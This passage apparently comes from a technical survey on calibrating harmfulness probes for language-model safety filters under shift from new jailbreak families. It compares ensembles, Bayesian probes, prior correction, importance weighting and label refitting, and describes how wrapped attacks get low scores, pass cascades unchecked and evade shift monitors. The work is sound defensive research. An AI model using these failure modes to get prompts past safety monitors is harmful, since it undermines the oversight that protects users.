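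## Whether averaging several probes restores calibration

An operator has no labelled attacks for checking calibration when a new jailbreak family first appears. Averaging several probes doesn't require such labels. It could help if probes that agree on familiar prompts disagree on unfamiliar ones, because the disagreement would move the average away from a confident mistake.

### How averaging lowers confidence

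Suppose five calibrated probes assign log-odds of −4, −1, 0, 2 and 3 to a wrapped attack. These correspond to probabilities of 0.02, 0.27, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.95, which average 0.52. With the average, the attack gets a second check instead of the near-certain "benign" that the first probe alone would give.

Averaging doesn't correct an error that all the probes share. In the worked example, the frozen map gives log-odds of −4 at a score of −1, which is a probability of about 0.02, but the correct probability there was 0.50 once the new family arrived. If all five probes give log-odds of −4, their average probability is still about 0.02.

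Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, put this into a formula. They measure overconfidence as the Brier score minus the average of p(1 − p), which is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For equally weighted members, their result simplifies to

overconfidence of the average = average overconfidence of the members − 2·(variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over prompts)

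The variance is 0.13 for the five probes that disagree and zero for the five that agree.

The formula applies to averaged probabilities. Averaging log-odds is less sensitive to a single probe that disagrees with the others. If four probes give log-odds of −8 and the fifth gives 3, the average probability is 0.19, but the average log-odds are −5.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.003. The hypothetical cascade would check the prompt if it averaged probabilities and pass it if it averaged log-odds. For linear probes that read the same activation vector, averaging the log-odds produces another linear probe, whose weight vector is the average of the individual probes' weight vectors.

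An average of 0.52 shows that the probes disagree, but it doesn't mean that 52% of such prompts are harmful. A harmless prompt in an odd format could split the probes in the same way, and the share of such prompts that are harmful depends on who is sending them.

Averaging probes can't correct an error they all share. On any set of prompts, the mean of the averaged predictions equals the average of the probes' individual means, so if every probe underestimates the share of harmful prompts, the average does too. The three probe designs that McKenzie and colleagues plotted mostly underestimated the stakes of conversations, so averaging them would probably have kept most of the error.

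### Where disagreement between probes can come from

Deep networks trained from different random seeds make different predictions because their training loss has many minima and each run ends in a different one. Regularised logistic regression has a single minimum, so five seeds give nearly the same probe, with small differences in where the optimiser stopped. Without regularisation, a probe with more dimensions than training prompts can vary between seeds, since many weight vectors separate the training data equally well. Kramár and colleagues found large differences between seeds, especially for nonlinear probes, but they used this variation to pick a better probe and did not average the probes.

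Developers of linear probes have to create diversity on purpose, for example by training each probe on a random resample of the prompts. A resample drawn with replacement contains about 63% of the original prompts, so the weights differ somewhat, but every resample has the same flaws. The invented probe from the section on jailbreak families put three times as much weight on phrasing as on content. Phrasing predicts the label in every resample, so all five probes would rely on it. They would all give harmful requests in unfamiliar phrasing a score near −1, and the average probability would stay near 0.02.

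Probes can also read different layers or token positions. Reading several positions could help with attacks like those Doda examined, which scored high on the request's tokens and low at the end of the prompt. But the benign XSTest prompts also scored high at some token, so disagreement between positions would also raise the probability assigned to many harmless prompts.

Different readout types, such as logistic regression and decision trees, can disagree under shift even if they perform equally well on the source data, as they did in tests by Luo and colleagues. A more targeted approach is to train five probes, each with a different jailbreak family left out of its training data, so that each known family is new to one probe. However, the other four probes were trained on that family, whereas a truly new family is new to all five, so tests on known families would overstate how much averaging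 helps.

All these probes read activations from the same language model, so if a wrapper makes an attack's activations look like those of ordinary prompts, no choice of training data or readout will let a probe distinguish the two.

A study of satellite images suggests how this can happen. In the preprint *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 frozen image networks and then corrupted the test images with clouds, sensor noise and motion blur. Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed their representations less under corruption than networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Their representations lost just as much information about the correct label, yet their probes were more overconfident. Confident mistakes on strongly altered images made up about 14% of predictions, compared with 6% for the other networks. The evidence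 is correlational, as the team notes, but if a representation barely changes, every probe trained on it would stay about as confident as before.

### What ensembles of deep networks achieved

The best evidence for averaging comes from whole networks trained separately. Ovadia and colleagues averaged ten networks on the benchmark of corrupted images and scrambled ad data described earlier. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset. The last column covers a network with a probability distribution over only its final layer's weights.

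| Dataset | Percentile | One network | Temperature scaling | Ten networks averaged | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75th | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.275 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| ImageNet | 75th | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.148 |
| Criteo | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Criteo | 75th | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.162 |

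On both image datasets, the ensemble had the lowest error of the four methods at the median and the 75th percentile. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling was slightly better. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 were better. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come only from its size.

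On the ad data, averaging did not reduce ECE. It did raise AUROC and lower the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.366. This is the only one of the three tasks with two classes and a minority of positives, which makes it the most like a harmfulness filter, and it is also the one where the gain was in ranking and not in ECE. (Ovadia and colleagues also split the Brier score into parts, and by that measure the ensemble was better calibrated than most other methods over much of the range of shifts.)

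Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging also helped on natural shifts, such as a new scanner or hospital. Averaging three classifiers chosen at random from their pool gave better calibration than a single classifier, whichever calibration method they used. The pool contained several network architectures, so the averaged classifiers could differ in more than their random seeds.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

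Averaging calibrated classifiers does not generally give a calibrated classifier. Suppose two calibrated probes rely on independent evidence, the classes are equally common, and both probes assign a prompt a probability of 0.9. Each probe contributes odds of 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99, while the average of 0.9 is too low.

Rahaman and Thiery measured this effect on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, without any distribution shift.

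| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.86 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.77 |

Averaging improved calibration when the networks were overconfident and made it six times worse when they were already calibrated. Some of that harm was unavoidable, because the average can't be more confident in its predicted class than its members are on average. The members' average confidence was about 71%, but the averaged prediction was right 78% of the time. Fitting one temperature after averaging corrected most of the underconfidence.

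Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached a similar conclusion in theory and on CIFAR-100. Calibrating the members does not guarantee a calibrated ensemble, so the ensemble needs its own calibration step. A July 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard but notes that their advantage narrows once the members are calibrated.

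Roschewitz and colleagues found that applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower error on shifted images than applying it afterwards. On the original distribution, scaling after averaging gave lower error for five of the eight tasks. Both results could occur if averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident on the original distribution. A shift that makes each member overconfident would then offset that underconfidence, whereas calibrating after averaging would already have removed it.

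Suppose five probes each have the worked example's score distributions, any two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.8 within a class, and the new jailbreak family lowers every probe's average harmful score from 2 to 0. The table uses the cascade from the first section, in which prompts with a probability below 0.005 pass unchecked. The last row is approximate.

| Design | Benign source prompts that need a check | New attacks that pass unchecked |
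|---|---|---|
| One calibrated probe | 25% | 9% |
| Average five scores, then calibrate | 17% | 11% |
| Calibrate each probe, then average probabilities | 33% | 4% |

Averaging the scores raises AUROC on the new family from 0.92 to 0.94, but more attacks pass unchecked. The averaged score is less noisy, so the map fitted to it on the source is steeper, which makes the probabilities of low-scoring attacks even more extreme. If the probes' errors were independent, AUROC would reach 0.999 and 28% of the new attacks would pass unchecked. The calibration slope on the new family is 0.5 in every row except the last, where the averaged probabilities no longer follow a straight line in log-odds.

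Calibrating each probe before averaging lets fewer attacks through, but it also sends a third of benign prompts to be checked. Lowering the cutoff on a single probe would have a similar effect, so part of the gain comes from flagging more prompts rather than from having more information.

Ensembling and adding unrelated images to the calibration set each tend to lower confidence, and together they can lower it too much. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding these images helped the single classifiers they tested but often worsened the calibration of ensembles, both on shifted images and on the original distribution.

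Rahaman and Thiery also tested averaging followed by temperature scaling on images with added noise. ECE was 0.017, compared with 0.066 for single networks and 0.151 for the plain average. But they had trained the networks on only 1,000 images with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and tends to make networks underconfident. The noise test also doesn't include an average of individually calibrated networks, so it doesn't settle which order is better under shift.

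In another of their experiments, predictions averaged over 30 networks became less certain for test images further from the training set, as they should. But errors grew faster than uncertainty, so overconfidence still increased with distance.

### Averaging over a distribution of probes

Bayesian methods replace a handful of probes with the posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors. The posterior assigns higher probability to vectors that fit the training labels and were considered plausible before training. The probe's output is the average of σ(w·x + b) over the posterior.

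If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, the score for a prompt has a mean m and a variance v, and a standard approximation for the average is

p ≈ σ(m/√(1 + πv/8))

Here π is the number 3.14, not the share of harmful prompts. If the mean score m is −4 and the variance v is close to zero, the probability p is 0.02. If v is 16, p rises to about 0.18. The variance is large when the activation points in directions in which the training prompts varied little, so unfamiliar prompts get less extreme probabilities. The variance doesn't change the sign of the mean score, so p stays below 0.5 however large v gets. The method can therefore send a missed attack to a second check but cannot identify it as an attack.

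Averaging also protects against only some kinds of novelty. If the training prompts varied a lot along the direction a wrapper moves the activation, and that variation was unrelated to the label, the posterior for the probe's weight on that direction will be concentrated near zero. The variance then stays small, and the attack still gets a low probability.

The tests so far are discouraging. In the table from Ovadia and colleagues, the Bayesian last layer is the method closest to a Bayesian probe, and its median ECE was higher than the plain network's on all three datasets. They also tried a Gaussian process as the last layer on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than the other last-layer methods. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and with a linear kernel those functions are linear, so it amounts to a Bayesian linear probe.

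Lehmann and colleagues tested temperature scaling and an ensemble on frozen features, which is the setting of a harmfulness probe. Neither could counteract the loss of calibration under corruption. The ensemble's failure is expected from the argument about seeds, since its five linear probes differed only in random seed.

Their Gaussian-process probe with a linear kernel roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Plain probes averaged an ECE between 0.03 and 0.04 on clean images, so the Gaussian-process probe's was probably around 0.1. It seems to have become less confident on all images, not just the corrupted ones. It was also harder to fit, and an earlier version with a more flexible kernel gave unstable results for several networks.

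*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) reports better results on the different question of measuring a probe's uncertainty. Its probes work with very few examples and distinguish uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by the model's vague representation of the concept. They also detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as classic methods. An operator could use this signal to send unfamiliar prompts to a second check, but it doesn't give the probability that a prompt is harmful.

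### Detection gains on unseen jailbreaks

No published study appears to have measured whether averaging several harmfulness probes improves calibration on unseen jailbreaks. The nearest results concern detection.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades on harmful prompts that included unseen transformations and about 2,500 successful attacks by human red-teamers. A probe followed by a large classifier sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a probe with a low enough threshold remove many more would-be false alarms than real attacks. They did not average any scores, and their detection metric measures only ranking, not calibration.

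Kramár and colleagues also lowered the error rate, by following a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, without measuring calibration. Known jailbreaks and automated attacks appeared only in their test sets, so their results cover attack types that the probe had not been trained on. In both studies, the second classifier is a full language model, which is likely to make different mistakes from a probe. Five probes that share one model's activations add almost no computation, but they are less likely to have the uncorrelated errors that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues credit for the gain.

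## Whether shift-aware calibration works for new jailbreaks

Averaging several probes uses no information about the traffic that arrives after calibration. Shift-aware methods keep the probe and change its calibration map, either by using data from the new traffic or by preparing for a shift. Each method assumes something about what changes, and a new jailbreak family can violate that assumption.

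An operator without new labels can't avoid such an assumption. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple example. In a version for filters, every new prompt has the same features and score, but a quarter of the prompts are harmful in one world and three quarters in another. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so any method gives the same probability in both, and that probability is off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

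Their preprint, from September 2026, also compares most of the methods below. It tests them on language models acting as judges, which read an answer and state how likely it is to be correct, as a number between 0 and 1. The answers come from eight domains, such as maths, code and summarisation. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 answers from another, which gave 448 transfers in the main experiment. The maps are the same ones used for probe scores, although here they are applied to a judge's stated confidence.

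### Correcting for the share of harmful prompts

Prior correction keeps the fitted curve and adds the change in the prior log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π_new/(1 − π_new)) − log(π_old/(1 − π_old))

Prior correction needs only the new share of harmful prompts, π_new, and is exact under label shift. In the worked example, where that share drops to 1%, it gives the correct map, 4s − 4.6.

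A new jailbreak family violates the assumption. In the worked example, with the new family and 1% harmful prompts, the corrected map gives a probability of 0.0002 at a score of −1, but the true probability is 0.01. The uncorrected map gives 0.02, which is closer because its two errors nearly cancel.

In the invented cascade, prior correction cuts the share of benign prompts that need a second check from 25% to about 3%, but it raises the share of new attacks that pass unchecked from 9% to 43%. The correction is still right for the attacks the developer knew about, and leaving it out causes many unnecessary checks.

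Operators rarely know the new share of harmful prompts. Afrin and Shihab estimated it from unlabelled scores with a method that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002. The method starts from the old share, computes a corrected probability of harm for every new prompt, takes the average as the new share, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Under label shift, it converges to the right answer if there is enough data. With the new jailbreak family, it estimates that about 19% of prompts are harmful when the true share is 50%, because it assigns low probabilities to low-scoring attacks. The probability at a score of −1 then drops from 0.02 to 0.004, just under the cascade's lower cutoff.

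In Afrin and Shihab's simulation of pure label shift, this method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, whereas a correction using the true class ratio reached 0.173. On the real transfers, this method was the only one with a worse average Brier score than the raw confidences. The difference was 0.023, although its confidence interval includes zero.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting refits the map on the old labelled prompts but gives more weight to those that resemble the new traffic:

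loss = −Σᵢ w(xᵢ)·[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], with w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x)

Nobody knows these two densities, so developers estimate their ratio. They train a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts, and if c(x) is its probability that x came from the target, the weight is

w(x) = (n_source/n_target)·c(x)/(1 − c(x))

The method needs unlabelled target prompts. It also assumes that the shift is purely covariate shift and that the source data includes examples of every kind of target prompt. If both assumptions hold and the weights are exact, the weighted source loss equals the target loss on average.

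The teaching-platform example from earlier meets both conditions. Break-in requests fall from 90% to 10% of the prompts that score 0.55, so they get a weight of 1/9. Course exercises rise from 10% to 90%, so they get a weight of 9. The weighted share of harmful prompts is 0.9/9 = 0.1, which is correct. But this works only if the weights depend on something besides the score. Both kinds of prompt score 0.55, so weights computed from the score alone would be equal and the calibration map would still output 0.9.

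Unequal weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²

Suppose ten of 1,000 calibration prompts resemble the new family and get a weight of 50 each, while the other 990 get 0.5 each. The weights sum to 995 and their squares to 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is about 39. The ten prompts have about half the total weight, so one wrong label among them noticeably changes the calibration map.

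The effective sample size, n_eff, shrinks quickly as the distributions move apart. If the weights average 1, n_eff is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. For two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by δ, that average is e^(δ²), so 1,000 prompts have an effective size of about 368 after a shift of one standard deviation and 18 after a shift of two. Small shifts add up across many dimensions. If each of 4,096 independent coordinates moved by 0.05 standard deviations, δ² would be 10.24, and Cunningham and colleagues' 70,000 prompts would have an effective size of two or three.

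Pampari and Ermon first tested importance weighting with exact weights, on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes whose ratio they changed. When the ratio went from 1:4 to 4:1, ECE was 0.163 for ordinary Platt scaling, 0.040 for the weighted version and 0.037 for Platt scaling fitted on labelled target images. This was close to a best case for weighting, because the change was label shift and they knew the true weights from setting the ratios themselves.

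Pampari and Ermon then estimated the weights for 20 transfers between image collections, such as product photos and clip art. Weighted Platt scaling beat the unweighted version in 18 of them and tied in one. Weighting helped temperature scaling in only 11. In seven of the 20 transfers, weighted Platt scaling was worse than no calibration. From Amazon product photos to photos taken with a digital SLR, ECE was 0.038 with no calibration, 0.082 with unweighted Platt scaling and 0.125 with weighted Platt scaling. They suspect that poor weights or too few validation images cause such failures. Adding noise to exact weights could also make the result worse than no calibration.

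Gong and colleagues cite two more methods that use a source-target classifier in the same way, including one that Park and colleagues published in 2020.

A jailbreak wrapper that never occurs in the calibration set breaks the overlap assumption. The source-target classifier then separates the two sets perfectly and gives every source prompt a c(x) near zero, so all the weights are tiny. Developers usually clip extreme weights and rescale the rest to average 1. This turns equally tiny weights into ones, so refitting reproduces the frozen calibration map.

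This happened in the judge audit. The classifier told source questions from target questions with a median AUROC of 1.0, and weighted and plain Platt scaling had the same Brier score, 0.362. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24 because the weights contained no information, although an operator would normally read that value as a sign that the weights are fine. The classifier's AUROC is also worth checking, since a value near 1 means there is nothing to reweight. Afrin and Shihab ruled out a bug by constructing a shift in which weighting had to matter. The Brier score there was 0.324 with plain Platt scaling, 0.256 with estimated weights and 0.257 with exact weights.

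The weights also collapse for safety classifiers. In the June preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) estimated density ratios from the embeddings of four text-moderation classifiers. For three of them, the classifier trained to tell source from target data separated the two perfectly, and every weight fell to the lower clipping limit. Leong used the weights for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The results are therefore for coverage, which is how often the set contains the true label, and not for calibrated probabilities. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratio raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong measured these gains on one kind of shift, a change over time.

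Using fewer features increases the overlap between old and new prompts, which is also why Pampari and Ermon choose features on which the two sets look alike. But with fewer features, it is less plausible that prompts with the same features are equally harmful in both sets. The extreme case is to keep only the score. In the worked example, old and new scores overlap well, but at a score of −1, 2% of the old prompts were harmful compared with 50% of the new ones, and no weighting by score can correct that difference.

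### Softening the confidence of unfamiliar prompts

Density-aware methods give each prompt its own temperature, which grows with the prompt's distance from known data. A simple version is

p = σ(z/T(x)), with T(x) = t₀ + t₁·d(x)

where z is the calibrated log-odds, d(x) is the distance from the prompt's activation to its nearest neighbours in the training set, and the developer fits t₀ and t₁ on labelled source prompts. The method needs no target data. It assumes that prompts far from the training set deserve less confidence, and that the fitted relation between distance and overconfidence continues to hold further out.

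A wrapped attack might well be far away. The missed jailbreaks Doda examined differed from benign prompts mostly in directions the probe ignores, and a distance computed on the whole activation would include those directions. In the worked example with equal classes, an attack that scores −2 gets a probability of 0.0003 from the frozen map and passes unchecked. With a temperature of 2, it gets 0.02 and goes to the second check.

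Like the Bayesian average, softening can send a missed attack to a second check but can't identify it as an attack. It also sends harmless prompts in a new language or file format to the second check, because they too are far from the training data. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature pulls the probability for every unfamiliar prompt towards 0.5, which is far too high if 1% of traffic is harmful. A developer could apply the temperature only to the evidence term and then add the prior log-odds, so that the probability for very unfamiliar prompts ends up near 0.01.

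The published results are on images. Roschewitz and colleagues added Density-Aware Calibration, a method that computes such distances at several layers of the network, to several calibration maps. It helped considerably on the mammography task and did little on three other tasks. On tissue slides with a different staining protocol, it made two of the calibration maps worse.

### Adding unrelated data to the calibration set

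Roschewitz and colleagues got steadier gains by mixing unrelated images into the calibration set. They used photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including the medical ones. Adding about 10% as many photographs as there were ordinary calibration images gave a good balance between calibration on shifted and original data. Temperature scaling with these added images was at least as good as energy-based calibration, a recent method designed for shifted inputs. The harm to ensembles was clearest on the retina, mammography and tissue tasks.

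The idea doesn't carry over easily to a harmfulness filter. In one of these tasks, a photo of tree bark belongs to none of the 17 animal classes, so any confident prediction about it is wrong, and fitting on such photos lowers the calibrated confidence. But every prompt is either harmful or benign, and an irrelevant one is benign. Adding gibberish labelled "benign" would push the map towards scoring odd prompts as safe, including harmful requests in a new jailbreak wrapper.

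A developer could instead label the unrelated prompts harmful or benign at random. If the developer adds 100 unrelated prompts that score like the benign ones to 500 benign and 500 harmful prompts from the worked example, about 50 of the 600 low-scoring prompts will be labeled harmful. A map that fits this set then gives no prompt a probability below about 0.08. Every benign prompt would be above the cascade's lower cutoff of 0.005, so the first stage would no longer save any work. Using far fewer unrelated prompts would lower this minimum probability but also weaken the protection.

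### Calibrating on several attack families

Gong and colleagues calibrate without any target data, labelled or not. They collect labelled examples from several domains that the classifier was not trained on and fit one temperature to all of them. A second version groups the examples by their features, fits a temperature to each group, and gives a new input the temperature of the nearest group. The reasoning is that a more varied calibration set is more likely to contain something that resembles the target, which makes the density ratio in the weights above smaller. On Office-Home, a set of object images in four styles, they report an ECE 8.86 percentage points lower than that of methods designed to use unlabelled target images.

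The judge audit has a similar comparison. A temperature fitted on all domains except the target improved the Brier score by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.147 for a temperature fitted on a single domain. The pooled fit had seven times as many labels, so the variety of domains may not fully explain its larger improvement. The pooled fit also worsened the raw Brier score slightly more often, in 17% of transfers compared with 13%.

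For a harmfulness probe, the domains would be attack families. Suppose the developer calibrates the worked example on a mixture in which half of the harmful prompts follow N(2, 1) and the other half, from a wrapped family, follow N(0, 1). The resulting map gives a 0.34 probability of harm at a score of −1. If the next family also follows N(0, 1) and replaces the old attacks, the true probability at that score is 0.50, so the new map is much closer than the frozen map, which gives 0.02. If the next family instead follows N(−2, 1), the true probability is 0.50 at every score, but the new map gives only 0.06 at −2.

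With equal classes, the wider map also gives about 90% of benign prompts a score high enough for a second check, up from 25%. The extra checks are justified only if wrapped attacks are as common in live traffic as they were in the calibration set.

A developer can estimate how well shift-aware calibration works for new jailbreaks by leaving out each known family in turn, fitting the calibration map on the others and measuring calibration on the missing one. The held-out tests by Fomin and by Kirch and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the errors would vary a lot and that some rankings might reverse. Adding one family can also worsen results on another. *Beyond AUROC* describes detectors that compare a prompt with a bank of reference prompts, and changing the bank to catch one attack family better sometimes reduced the detection of others.

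### Refitting on a few labelled prompts

Calibrating on labels from the new traffic requires no assumption about how that traffic differs from the old. It still assumes that the labelled prompts represent the new traffic and that the chosen curve has roughly the right shape. The main results of the judge audit show that even a small number of labels can help. The change in Brier score is relative to the raw confidences, and the last column gives the share of transfers in which the map made the Brier score worse.

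| Method | Data from the new domain | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | None | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | None | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, seven domains pooled | None | −0.163 | 17% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | Unlabelled questions | −0.052 | 34% |
| Prior correction, estimated share | Unlabelled scores | +0.023 | 49% |
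| Temperature scaling, refitted | 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, refitted | 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Most of these improvements came from moving overconfident judges' confidences toward 0.5. The raw confidences had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5, and the best method lowered the average to 0.243, just below that. Temperature scaling does well here because raising the temperature only moves confidences toward 0.5. The judges also ranked answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.61.

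Results from four newer judges, with a raw Brier score of 0.299, are a better guide for a probe that ranks well. Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened their Brier score by 0.018 on average and harmed 55% of transfers, while refitting it on 16 labels improved the score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best raw score, 0.232. Scaling fitted on another domain worsened that score by 0.052 and refitting improved it by 0.052, though this is a single judge.

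In the worked example, the correct map for the new jailbreak family is 2s + 2. Refitting with Platt scaling can recover this map, but refitting with temperature scaling can't because it has no intercept.

Platt scaling also needs fewer labels than isotonic regression. Suppose the operator has 100 labelled prompts from the new traffic, half of them attacks. By the usual large-sample formula, the fitted Platt curve has a standard error of about 7 percentage points at a score of −1, where the true probability is 0.50. Isotonic regression relies on prompts with nearby scores. Only about 12 of the 100 prompts score within a quarter point of −1, which gives a standard error of about 14 points. Halving that error to match Platt scaling would take roughly four times as many labels. With only 16 labels, Platt scaling's standard error at that score is about 19 points. This is still imprecise, but much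 better than a frozen map that is wrong by 48 points. Afrin and Shihab did not try refitting isotonic regression on 16 labels.

Labelled attacks are hard to find. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 100 random prompts contain one attack on average. An operator can collect attacks separately, for instance from red-teamers, fit the map on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, and then apply prior correction. For a 1% share of attacks, the correction changes the map from 2s + 2 to 2s − 2.6. This is valid if the collected attacks resemble the real ones, because the data used to fit the map then differs from live traffic only in its share of attacks.

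Labels from the filter's own second stage are less useful. They don't cover prompts below the lower cutoff, so the refit extrapolates to the range where the missed attacks are. If the new jailbreak family reversed the ranking, a Platt fit could take a negative slope, but it would then give ordinary harmful requests low probabilities. Afrin and Shihab allowed only slopes of zero or more, and a fifth of their source fits had a slope below 0.01, which makes the output almost constant.

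### Knowing when a map has stopped working

Operators would like a warning that calibration will fail before they label new data. Afrin and Shihab found that the change in the share of positives between the old and new data, which for the judges is the change in accuracy, was a weak predictor of how much transferred Platt scaling changed the Brier score, even though it enters the lower bound on calibration error described earlier. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers.

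They also turned the bound into a test that rejects a map only when its calibration error must exceed 0.1. The test never wrongly rejected a map, but it missed most of the bad ones. It caught none with up to 256 labels, including the 16 used to refit a map, and 13% with 1,024. The best predictor of trouble on the target was the Brier score of the raw confidences on those 16 labelled answers, and this held for both sets of answers.

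A better Brier score did not guarantee better decisions either. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 and abstained on the rest, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains raised the expected cost from 0.507 to 0.728. The scaling pushed so many probabilities below the cutoff that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%.

A monitor can at least detect that scores have changed without needing labels. Leong compared the latest 100 scores of a safety classifier with a fixed reference window and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 prompts on average. But the shifted streams were mostly harmful prompts compared with a benign reference, a far bigger change than a few attackers would cause. If a new jailbreak wrapper appears in 1% of traffic, it can change the cumulative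 distribution of scores by at most 0.01, but a standard test on two windows of 100 detects only gaps of about 0.19 or more. False alarms also rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic until Leong recalibrated the monitor on such traffic.

### Tests on harmfulness detectors

No published study appears to have tested any of these corrections on the probabilities of a harmfulness probe. The nearest experiments move a cutoff.

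The simplest shift-aware method sets the cutoff so that a chosen share of fresh benign prompts scores above it, which requires no attack examples. The linear probe in *Beyond AUROC*, trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, flagged 19.8% of real users' benign prompts on Llama-2 with a cutoff meant to flag 5%. Resetting the cutoffs on real users' prompts brought the detectors' false-alarm rates closer to the target. At the new cutoffs, however, detectors rarely caught some attack families on which they had high AUROC. This matches the worked example, because fresh benign prompts provide no information about where attacks score.

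The number of benign prompts limits how precise such a cutoff can be. Luo and colleagues bound the sampling error by √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) for m benign prompts, with probability 1 − δ. With 500 prompts and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the entire 1% of benign prompts that a filter might be allowed to flag. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, but any shift in the benign scores adds to it.

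Luo and colleagues also used labels from the new traffic. They adjusted the cutoff of their tree-based internal score using a labelled slice of each shifted set, apparently 20% of it. F1 rose from 0.559 to 0.664 on WildJailbreak and from 0.688 to 0.749 on French translations, but fell slightly on Chinese ones, from 0.731 to 0.719. On WildJailbreak, the frozen Platt map reached an F1 of 0.667 without any new labels, and the best possible cutoff gave 0.678, so the labels did not improve on the frozen map's decisions. The map's probabilities, however, were still poorly calibrated on that set.
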